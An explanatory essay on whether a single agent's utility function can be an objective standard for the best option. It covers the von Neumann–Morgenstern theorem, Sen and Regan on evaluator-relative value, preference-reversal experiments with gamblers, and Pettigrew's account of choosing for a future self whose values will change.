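# Can one agent's utility function be an objective standard for the best option when people differ and change?

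## What it means to judge an option by a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers or values. The agent is whoever chooses, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a government, and a higher number means that the agent ranks the outcome higher. Economists use utility functions to model how people shop, save and insure themselves. Philosophers are also interested in them because, if one function can capture all of an agent's aims, it seems that anyone could compute which option is best.

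A utility function belongs, at least initially, to one agent at one time, so the option it ranks highest may not be objectively best. People want different things, the same person wants different things at thirty and at seventy, and someone often has to choose on behalf of others.

### From preferences to numbers

Most options have uncertain results, so the utilities have to be usable for comparing risky options as well as certain ones. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

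Maximising expected utility differs from maximising expected money. In an example from the textbook chapter *Utilities*, the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so 100 dollars has a utility of 10 and 400 dollars a utility of 20. An even chance of 400 dollars or nothing is worth 200 dollars on average, but its expected utility is 10, so someone with this utility function would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 100 dollars.

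It is fair to ask why anyone's preferences should fit such a formula at all. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, gave the classic answer in 1947. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities (a certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of one), and they laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
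- Transitivity: an agent who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, also ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability at which a gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, she also prefers a gamble that gives L with some probability, and otherwise N, to a gamble that gives M with that same probability, and otherwise N. Indifference carries over in the same way.

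The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value of u.

The proof also shows how to find the function. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The outcome's utility is that gamble's probability of yielding the best outcome. Independence allows one to replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to an overall chance of the best outcome and a chance of the worst. The agent prefers whichever lottery offers the larger chance of the best.

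All four axioms have critics, but independence has drawn the most criticism. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. The first choice is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. Under independence, removing it should not change which option a person prefers, so no utility function fits both answers. One can conclude that these people are making a mistake or that the axiom is too demanding. Either way, the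 theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben both rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as A, B, C. Ana finds B as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. Ben finds B as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. If C is worth 0 and A is worth 10 on each person's scale, B is worth 6 to Ana and 4 to Ben.

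Now each of them must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble has an expected utility of 5 for both. Ana should take B, because its utility for her is 6, and Ben should gamble, because B's utility for him is only 4. They agree about the options and the probabilities, and neither has made an error.

The scale from 0 to 10 was an arbitrary choice. A positive affine change replaces u with au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, this changes each lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, so the lotteries stay in the same order. With 2u + 3, Ana's figures become 15 for B and 13 for the gamble, and she still takes B. Other changes do not preserve the order of all lotteries. Squaring Ana's numbers keeps A above B and B above C, but it puts the gamble above B.

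| | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, u | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | B |
| Ana, 2u + 3 | 23 | 15 | 3 | 13 | B |
| Ana, u squared | 100 | 36 | 0 | 50 | Gamble |
| Ben, u | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Gamble |

By the theorem, only positive affine changes to a utility function leave every verdict unchanged. A single utility value therefore carries no information by itself, but the relative sizes of the gaps between values do. On either of Ana's valid scales, the gap from C to B is 60 per cent of the gap from C to A.

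The lottery procedure therefore gives no way to compare Ana's 10 with Ben's 10. Each is the top of a scale whose length and starting point someone picked for convenience. As *Utilities* points out about a similar pair, the procedure can't rule out that one person's favourite option brings great satisfaction while the other's is misery, with even worse alternatives. Saying that one person gains more or less utility than another is an interpersonal comparison, which needs a further assumption, and so does adding Ana's utilities to Ben's.

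### Three senses of "objective"

Is it an objective matter that B is the best option? The word can mean at least three things here.

A verdict is objective relative to a utility function if, given the function, the probabilities and the options, it is a matter of fact which option comes out best. Ana's verdict is objective in this sense, since she could miscount and Ben could correct her. A standard is shared if every agent concerned reaches the same verdict by it, and Ana and Ben have no such standard. A standard is attitude-independent if its verdict does not depend on what anyone prefers. If Ben came to value B at 6, he and Ana would agree on B, but their agreement would still depend on their preferences and could end if those changed again.

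The probabilities raise a similar issue, since people often have different information. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, describes a fair coin that has landed under someone else's palm. The person who tossed it can see the result. For everyone else, the right betting odds are one to one, and anyone who bet at ten to one would be making a mistake that others in the same position could point out. Sen calls this positional objectivity, meaning that a claim can depend on a person's position without being that person's whim.

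### Sen and Regan on whose function counts

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, suggested in 1982 that in ethics the idea of a position might rescue a standard that gives different agents different functions. The law professor Donald Regan disputed this. Both were considering moral theories that assign each agent an "objective function", a ranking of states of affairs that the agent ought to maximise. Such a function does not record anyone's tastes. *Against Evaluator Relativity* (Regan 1983) calls a theory of this kind evaluator-neutral if everyone gets the same function and evaluator-relative if different agents get different ones. For example, a theory is evaluator-relative if Jones's function gives extra weight to the welfare of Jones's children and Smith's function gives extra weight to the welfare of Smith's.

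Evaluator-relative functions can represent a rule against killing even to prevent more killings, which a single function cannot. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, describes a case in which Belle is about to kill two innocent people and you can stop her only by killing a third. Many people judge that you must not kill the third person, but a shared ranking on which fewer killings are better favors doing so. Ranking your killings as worse than Belle's on that shared ranking doesn't solve the problem, because then Belle ought to kill if that would stop you from killing. Giving each agent a separate ranking, with that agent's own killings near the bottom, does solve it.

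Sen defends such rankings by comparing them to visual judgments. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both statements can be objective. In the same way, Sen argues, Othello cannot regard Desdemona's death as a bystander might, because he strangled her. Regan accepts the Everest example because different light reaches the two observers, which explains why their judgments differ. But when Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg, Jones and Smith are looking at the same broken leg, and Regan finds no comparable difference in "moral light" that could make it worse from Jones's position.

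Regan's main argument considers three things that "good from Jones's point of view" could mean. First, it could entitle Jones to call the outcome good without qualification. When Smith helps his own son, Jones must then say that Smith acted rightly but produced worse results, and he cannot explain why the act was right by citing an evaluation he rejects. Second, the phrase could apply only when someone is judging what Jones should do. It would then mean only "what the theory requires Jones to bring about", which gives no reason for the requirement. Third, every such judgment could include a reference to a position, as the judgments about Everest do, and Regan believes Sen intends this meaning. Jones can then truly say both that the broken leg is terrible from a father's position and that it is less bad from a stranger's. Regan asks why Jones should act on the first truth and not the second.

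Sen answered in 1983 that of all the roles in the system "one of these roles is his own", and that this settles which ranking Jones must use (quoted in Thomas 1997, *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*). Regan, who had anticipated this reply, does not think that Jones's occupying a father's position shows that he should evaluate from it. He concedes that his argument is weaker here than against the other readings, and that only a worked-out account of what is good, which neither side had, would decide the matter. Sen's answer seems good enough for objectivity relative to a function, because it picks out one function for each agent, but it doesn't supply a standard that all agents share.

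Regan also shows the problems that arise without a neutral function. If Jones asks Smith which child to help, the theory requires Jones to help his own son and requires Smith to advise him to help Smith's. The two fathers can also end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose each can give his own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2, neither can influence the other, and each counts his own child three times as heavily. Helping his own child scores 3 and helping the other's scores 2, so both help their own, and each child gets 1. If both had followed a neutral function, each child would have got 2. Regan holds that evaluator-neutral theories cannot produce cases like this, in which everyone does what the theory requires whatever the others do, and everyone ends up worse off as a result.

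One kind of agreement is still possible. Hammerton explains that, on the usual understanding of these theories, everybody accepts that Jones acts rightly in helping Jones's child and that Smith acts rightly in helping Smith's. They disagree only about which outcome is better. Ana and Ben can similarly agree that B is best by her function and the gamble is best by his. That helps if each of them makes a separate choice, but not if they must choose one option for both.

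Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, presses Regan's worry from another side. He grants that a theory may have one ranking per agent, but objects that this leaves open what "good-relative-to Jones" has to do with "good". If the phrase is only a label for whatever ranking yields the right acts, it might as well be "orange-relative-to Jones", and the theory would lose its appeal as an account of why the acts are right. Suikkanen replies in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-To*. Thomas holds that the values in a situation are the same for everyone, but that reasons for action depend on whether one is the person who would do the deed or an onlooker. On that account, a shared standard of value could exist and two people could still have reason to act differently.

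Sen's defence carries over only partly to Ana and Ben, because it works for differences of role and they differ in their preferences. A father's ranking could be correct for him whether or not he loves his child, and Hammerton notes that relative value need not depend on anyone's mental states. A standard can therefore be attitude-independent without being shared. But nothing in Ana's situation explains why B should be worth 6 to her and 4 to Ben. They are closer to another pair that Regan imagines, in a theory on which Jones should prize wilderness and Smith should ignore it, though no difference between the two men accounts for this. Ana's preferences could be counted as part of her position, but Sen recognises that if a position includes enough of a person's mental state, even a frightened man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun is positionally objective.

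### What the numbers stand for

People also disagree about what Ana's 6 refers to. On one view, utility only summarises consistent preferences. Ana would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were above 60 per cent, and the 6 is shorthand for this and similar facts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little more than this. They said that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it makes sense to calculate, and their theorem does not imply that Ana has the function in mind or tries to maximise it. On this view, it would be backwards to say that she takes B because its utility is 6, since the 6 is derived from her preferences.

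The rival view is that utility measures something in the mind that explains what people prefer. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, identified the good with pleasure and the bad with pain. In 1974, Robert Nozick objected with a thought experiment about an experience machine, which supplies every experience of a good life though none of it is real. Nozick argued that someone who spent a life in the machine would have led a bad one. If he is right, people care about more than how things feel from the inside. A defender of the rival view can reply that utility measures strength of desire instead of pleasure, since people desire real friends as well as the feeling of having them. But the defender then needs a way to measure strength of desire apart from choices.

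The two views differ on practical questions. Perhaps Ana likes B more than Ben does, or they like it equally and Ben minds risk less. If utility is a summary, the lottery procedure has captured all of it. If utility is a quantity in the mind, there is a further fact about which explanation is right, and the procedure may have mixed up how much each person likes B with how much each minds risk. Someone whose choices contradict one another has no utility function on the summary view, but on the mental view she may have one that her choices don't accurately reflect. Comparisons between people also look more promising if there is a common quantity to compare, although the theorem doesn't provide one.

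The summary view is the safer reading of the mathematics, but it leaves the advice to maximise utility with little content. Ana would follow that advice by choosing in line with her other preferences, but it wouldn't help her judge whether those preferences are any good.

### From one agent to several

Sen thinks that a view from no particular position, if one is possible at all, has to be built out of views from particular positions. He compares this task to the problems of social choice theory, which studies how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences. In this theory, an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several agents' preferences or utilities into one ranking or function. The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher. A dictatorial rule always follows the preferences of one fixed person,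 whatever the others prefer.

Dictatorial rules satisfy the Pareto condition, since whatever everyone prefers, the dictator prefers too. People who treat one agent's utility function as the standard for a whole group are using a dictatorial rule. Such a rule always gives a single verdict, but the other members of the group do not yet have a reason to accept it.

An agent's utility function can determine what is best beyond a single choice of her own only if several conditions hold. She must have one function at a time, which is doubtful for gamblers who choose one bet but put a higher price on another. The function must stay stable over time, or there must be a reason to let the earlier one bind the later, as when people save for old age or leave instructions in case of dementia. Where a decision affects several people, whether two neighbours, a household or a country, their gains and losses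 must be comparable, and there must be a defensible way to combine them. Where one person answers for others, as relatives do at a hospital bedside and jurors do in court, that person must resemble the people they speak for.

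## Gamblers whose choices and prices disagree

Ana's utility function came from asking her which gamble between A and C she finds exactly as good as B. A researcher can also learn what she prefers by offering her a choice between two options or asking her to put a price on each. If she has a single utility function, all of these methods should give the same ranking.

People's choices between bets often disagree with the prices they put on them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* that many people choose one bet over another and then ask a higher price for the bet they turned down. Psychologists and economists call this preference reversal. It raises the question of whether a person has one utility function even within an afternoon.

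### One pair of bets

The experiments used pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. One bet in each pair, the safe bet, offers a high chance of a modest prize, and the other, the long shot, offers a lower chance of a large one. In a typical pair, the safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning 4 dollars and otherwise loses 1 dollar. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning 16 dollars and otherwise loses 1.50. Their expected values are:

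- Safe bet: (35 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 36 = 139 / 36, or about 3.86 dollars.
- Long shot: (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 = 138.50 / 36, or about 3.85 dollars.

Suppose Carla chooses the safe bet over the long shot. Later she receives a ticket for each bet and has to name the lowest price she would sell it for. She asks $3.50 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot.

Her lowest selling price for a bet should be the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet. So she finds the long shot as good as 5 dollars and the safe bet as good as 3.50. Since she prefers 5 dollars to 3.50, transitivity requires her to prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet. Her prices imply that the long shot has the higher expected utility, while her choice implies that the safe bet does. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious person who chooses the safe bet should also ask more for it than for the long shot.

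Carla's answers also expose her to what economists call a money pump. A trader sells her the long shot for $5, lets her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safe bet back for $3.50. She is now $1.50 poorer and has no bet, and the trader can start again.

### From the laboratory to the casino

In the first of their three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between bets and, about an hour later, to set selling prices for them. The students earned money for taking part but did not play the bets. Every time they had chosen a safe bet, 127 students (73 per cent) asked more for the long shot they had rejected. The opposite reversal, asking more for a safe bet after choosing the long shot, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as those who were consistent,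 so indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals.

The second experiment asked for buying prices, the most that a person would pay to play. Reversals became less common, though they still mostly ran in the predicted direction. Someone who pays for a bet ends up with less money, win or lose, than if she had played it for free, so her buying prices could disagree with her choices if her utility function were suitably curved. No utility function allows this disagreement for selling prices, yet selling prices produced more reversals.

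In the third experiment, the researchers tried to rule out carelessness as a cause. They saw 14 students one at a time, played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings, up to 8 dollars. Each student made every choice and set every price three times. The third answer was binding, and students were reminded of their earlier answers before giving it. After a student named a price for a bet, the wheel generated a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise the student played the bet. This rule gave students a reason to price honestly, because asking too much risked missing a good sale and asking too little risked a bad one. But six of the 14 still reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

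The same researchers then ran the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) analysed 53 completed games by 44 players, who bought chips with their own money. Seven of the players worked as dealers. Players chose the safe bet from a favourable pair 229 times, and in 185 of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot.

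| Experiment | Participants | Price | Stakes | Safe-bet choices reversed | Long-shot choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | 14 students | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 players | Selling | Own money | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which players could pay the dealer to take away. These bets help to rule out the explanation that people overprice long shots because they enjoy playing them or hope to drive a bargain. With unfavourable bets, those habits would have made the predicted reversals less likely. But of the 112 times players chose the bet with the large possible loss over the one with the small loss, they later priced the chosen bet as the worse of the two 85 times.

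Economists had reasons to distrust these results, since psychologists had run the experiments and most of the students had nothing at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to remove the effect by controlling for such flaws. They compared students who received a flat fee with students whose pay depended on their answers. Of the safe-bet choices, 56 per cent led to a reversal among students on the flat fee and 70 per cent among the others. Real money did not eliminate the reversals, but the increase may not mean much, because this measure counts only people who chose the safe bet and can change with the mix of choosers.

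### Slips, constructed answers or undiscovered preferences

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple model in which each person has a single ranking and sometimes misreports it, and the data from all three of their experiments did not fit. The model assumes that the probability p of truly preferring the safe bet is the same for choosing and pricing, and that each task has its own error rate. The data from each experiment are enough to solve for p, but the solution always requires p(1 − p) to be more than 0.25, which is impossible for any probability. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where errors should produce equally many reversals in each direction. In the first experiment, 42.5 per cent of all pairs of answers were reversals away from the safe bet and 3.1 per cent were reversals towards it.

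This rules out slips as the only cause, at least if they have no built-in direction. Randomness could still play a part. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both random choice and response mode, meaning how people have to answer, such as by choosing or by naming a price.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that choices and prices disagree because the two tasks lead people to think differently. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing, but usually by too little. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point, because she can compare their chances and their prizes directly. In the first experiment, selling prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below expected value, while those for long shots averaged $3.56 above it.

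The second experiment supports this account in more detail, because its 49 pairs varied in how much people could win and lose. When the long shot's possible loss was larger than the safe bet's, people chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when it was smaller. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes influenced prices but had almost no correlation with choices (−0.03). If people consulted a single function in both tasks, they would not produce this pattern.

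Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, generalised the explanation. They argue that people give payoffs more weight when pricing gambles than when choosing between them, because payoffs and prices are both sums of money. They report a similar reversal for preferences about time. They also conclude that their results contradict regret theory, in which people choose partly to avoid regretting their choice, and theories that keep a stable preference but drop the independence axiom. If they are right, a more permissive utility function will not solve the problem.

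Many psychologists conclude from such evidence that people construct their preferences when asked for them. On a stronger reading of this claim, Carla had no preference between the bets until she was asked, so neither answer could misreport one. On a weaker reading, she did have a preference and the pricing task distorted it. The casino paper leans towards the weaker reading, since it warns that people's shortcuts may "do an injustice to" their "underlying system of values". The reversals alone can't show which reading is correct, because the method of asking would affect the answer on either one.

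Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to remove the effect, later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. On this view, someone's first answer to an unfamiliar question is a poor guide to what they prefer, and reversals should fade as people see the results of their decisions. Some evidence supports this. Cox and Grether (1996) studied the effect with markets and incentives in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, and Collins and James credit them with making reversals less frequent. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals also ran about equally in both directions, as expected if they were ordinary mistakes.

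Casino dealers reversed too, but this is weak evidence against Plott. Long experience of roulette is not practice at pricing these bets, and most of the players completed only one game, in which they priced each bet once. The 14 students in the third experiment are a better test. They priced every bet three times before playing any of them and still reversed, so repetition without consequences does not seem to be enough to prevent reversals.

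A harder problem for Plott is that practice could create a preference as well as reveal one. If Carla sees other people pay 4 dollars for the long shot, she may lower her own price to match. Her answers will then be consistent, but partly because she has learned the going rate. To support Plott's view, an experiment would need to show that people reach the same ranking after practising in markets with different prices. If he is right, the utility function that should be the standard is the one a person would have after practice. That standard is hard to apply to decisions that most people make once, such as when to retire.

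### Do people want to be consistent?

Showing people the conflict and letting them decide may not settle which answer counts. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of the students from their third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so when the researchers demonstrated the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The interviews were hardly neutral, because the interviewer pressed harder the longer a student resisted.

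Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a fairer test. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six axioms, including transitivity and independence. For each, they decided whether to have a choice made for them using the rule or to make it themselves. About 85 per cent opted for the rule when it was a typical axiom. To check that people weren't just being agreeable, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 10 per cent accepted these.

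The participants then chose between lotteries, many of which came from earlier studies that had found violations. People who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Participants then saw each conflict between an axiom they had endorsed and their choices, and could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47 per cent of 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the axiom, in 13 per cent they dropped the axiom and kept their choices, and in 37 per cent they left the conflict unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a choice that someone revises to fit an axiom as a mistake by that person's own standards.

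Participants revised their lottery choices in 66 per cent of conflicts with transitivity but in only 34 per cent of conflicts with independence, and they left 47 per cent of the conflicts with independence unresolved. This difference matters because someone who satisfies transitivity but not independence may have a consistent ranking of lotteries that no expected utility formula can represent. An online experiment with 500 people gave even weaker support for independence. Participants revised their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and they revised them to fit its absurd opposite just as often.

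Two papers from 2026 have made the original result look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. The experiment was about the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others disappears. They confirm that people want to follow the axioms, but they find evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for this rule and for transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

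In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the design. They suspect that the absurd rules made the ordinary axioms look better by comparison, and that the abstract presentation hid good reasons for breaking those axioms. In one of their problems, a lottery is at least as likely as its rival to pay any given sum or more, so it seems plainly better. But there is a 20 per cent chance that it pays nothing while the rival pays 30 euros. A person who expects to regret that outcome might knowingly take the rival.

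Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, displayed the lotteries so that such comparisons were easy to see, and let everyone revise every choice, including those that already fitted the axioms. About a quarter of the observed patterns of behaviour were violations with a clear interpretation. Nearly 70 per cent of these were intentional, meaning that people kept the violation and ended up rejecting the axiom. However, the researchers chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, so their figure, like Nielsen and Rehbeck's, is not an estimate for everyday decisions. What people regard as a mistake seems to depend on which considerations the experimenter shows them.

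The axiom most relevant to preference reversal is transitivity, and there is fairly good evidence that people want to follow it. But Carla could become consistent either by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing the long shot after all. One could argue for trusting her choice over her price, because people are known to overweight the prize when they set prices. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about which method is more trustworthy. Her utility function can't be the basis for that judgment, because the two methods imply different utility functions.

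### Stability over months and years

Someone whose answers agree today may still want different things in ten years. Researchers study this by asking the same people the same questions again and calculating the correlation between their earlier and later answers. A high correlation means that people have kept their places relative to one another, though all their answers may have changed. If three people rate their willingness to take risks at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and later at 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 although all three have become more cautious.

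Low correlations are also hard to interpret, because people answer somewhat erratically even when nothing about them has changed. Suppose answers to a question correlate at 0.7 when people answer it twice within a week, and at 0.56 when they answer it five years apart. If the attitude did not change within the week, and the noise is similar each time, the underlying attitudes correlate at about 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8 over the five years, so much of the apparent change would be measurement error.

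In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults and tested 109 of them again after six months. A general factor, based mainly on how people described their own attitudes to risk, correlated at about 0.85 between the two sessions, which is high for a psychological trait. But people's self-descriptions correlated only weakly with what they did in tasks with real money, so the stable factor may not be what determines their choices between gambles.

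*Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) used a German panel in which 44,076 people aged 18 to 85 rated their general willingness to take risks. Willingness typically declined with age, though individuals differed in how much they changed. How people ranked relative to one another was moderately stable.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 panels with about 579,000 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*, the largest review so far. Self-reports were more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks, and different measures agreed poorly with one another. This poor agreement resembles preference reversal on a larger scale, since a person's apparent attitude to risk again depends on how a researcher measures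 it.

Personal values, such as how much someone cares about security or achievement, seem to change more slowly than particular wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys research in which people across many cultures organise their values along a few shared dimensions that persist over time. It also cites evidence that values differ between generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart explained this by arguing that early experience forms people's core values, so a society changes as younger people replace older ones. If he is right, a country's values can shift a good deal while most of its citizens keep theirs. A survey that compares people of different ages at one time can't distinguish this from individuals changing as they grow older, so it is important to follow the same people over time.

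Individuals also change. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more priority to close relationships and emotional stability. Some changes are much briefer. Hunger and arousal affect how people judge risks, and impatience can grow as a reward comes near. It would be wrong to treat these fluctuations as measurement error, but they are also a poor reason to say that someone has acquired new values. People also often come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. Kanwal and Tran note that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

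How much this matters for a decision depends on the margin between the options. Ana values B at 6 and the gamble between A and C at 5. If her value for B falls to 5.5 over the years, or varies by half a point depending on how someone asks, B is still her best option. If it falls to 4.5, her best option is the gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately chose bets with almost equal expected values, where a small difference in weighting can reverse the ranking, so their results do not imply that people's preferences are equally unreliable when one option is far better than another. For close cases, the results imply that a calculation may rank the options precisely even when the person has no settled preference for it to represent.

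## A pension choice made for a later self with other values

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses the case of Fernando to ask which utility function should guide a choice if a person's values will change before its effects arrive. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irreversibly to donating 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to opt in, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give that money to his children.

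Fernando's choice doesn't affect how his values will change, but some choices cause the change themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul considers people deciding whether to become parents. Someone who now prefers evenings with friends to evenings with a child may prefer the reverse after adopting. Her present values favour staying childless, but the values she would have as a parent favour adopting. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher, called such choices "big decisions". Emigration is another example. Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which summarises his view, cites research suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit their new society.

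Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age. He signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should still refuse. Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it. If the older man can't, Parfit argues, then in an ethically important sense he is not the person to whom she made the promise.

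### Do tastes really change?

In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without assuming that anyone's tastes change. If every apparent change of taste had such an explanation, a person would have one utility function for life, and Fernando's problem would disappear.

The idea works well in simple cases. Suppose you enjoy lemon sorbet most on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream most on Fridays. If someone asks you on a Monday which to deliver on Friday, you should ask for chocolate, because you value the pleasure equally on both days and only the flavour that provides it changes. For the same reason, someone who loves rollercoasters should probably not pay £50 today to visit a theme park at ninety.

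It is harder to say what Fernando values throughout his life. The best candidate may be getting whatever he endorses at the time. That value seems to favour opting out, because the donations would begin only after he retires, when he will no longer endorse them.

Pettigrew has two objections to judging each moment by the values a person holds at that moment. One is that this rule can count against spending years working towards something you value, which isn't irrational. For example, a woman thinking of writing a novel may care a great deal about having written one but very little about the process, and may know that writers stop caring about the achievement once they have it. The rule counts against writing the book because at no moment would she be getting what she then wants.

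The rule also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating, but police training would lead her to value conformity more, and she would end up more satisfied than in conservation. The rule requires her to join the police however much her values would have to change. If she were willing to accept any change that made her easier to satisfy, it is unclear in what sense she held her current values.

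### Wanting to want something else

People also have preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish he enjoyed Handel instead. One can represent this with a second-order utility function, which assigns numbers to having one set of values or another, and use it to choose which first-order values to act on. Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to this. The approach suits a man who cares only about serious things but would like to care a little more about frivolous ones. He has a reason to spend time with a friend who has the balance right.

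A second-order function helps Fernando less. He presumably approves of his generosity now, but by the time he retires he may approve just as strongly of putting his children first. If his second-order values change along with his first-order ones, he must choose between two second-order functions. A third-order function could change too, and most people have never thought about their preferences beyond that level.

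Another objection is that second-order values have no obvious claim to authority. The man who wishes he liked Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish as snobbish. Carla could likewise have revised either her price or her choice. Reflection can expose a contradiction in someone's values, but Pettigrew doubts that anyone can say what would count as improving values that are already consistent. Either set of values, old or new, may look worse when judged by the other.

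### One correct utility function for everyone

Another possibility is that one utility function is correct for everyone, and that people's values are their best estimates of it. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and says that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. Utility would then be an attitude-independent standard, because the correct function would stay the same whatever Fernando or anyone else preferred.

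On this account, a change in values is a change in beliefs about what is valuable. A new parent who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family may be describing the change accurately. The utility she assigns to an outcome is the average of its utilities under the functions that might be correct, weighted by her confidence in each function.

Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. Army life is worth 9 on the first and 1 on the second, while civilian life is worth 5 on both. Her utility for army life is therefore 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so she is indifferent. She knows that by the age of 30 she will be 90 per cent confident in one of the functions, but she can't tell which. If it is the first, she will value army life at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and if it is the second,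 at 1.8. These two values are equally likely and average 5, the same as her present utility, so Effie doesn't need to choose between her present and future values.

This works because Effie satisfies what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the Reflection Principle, which says that your confidence in a claim today should equal the average confidence you expect to have in it later. The principle is attractive when your later opinions will rest on more information. For example, if you are certain that tomorrow's forecast will leave you 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, you should be 70 per cent confident already.

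Fernando violates the principle because he knows which way his opinion will move. He is now confident that giving to charity is better but expects to become confident that giving to his children is better. Whether he should defer to the later opinion depends on how he comes to hold it. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. If Fernando will drift into his later view without discovering anything, he should disregard it and opt in. Pettigrew thinks most people would see the case this way.

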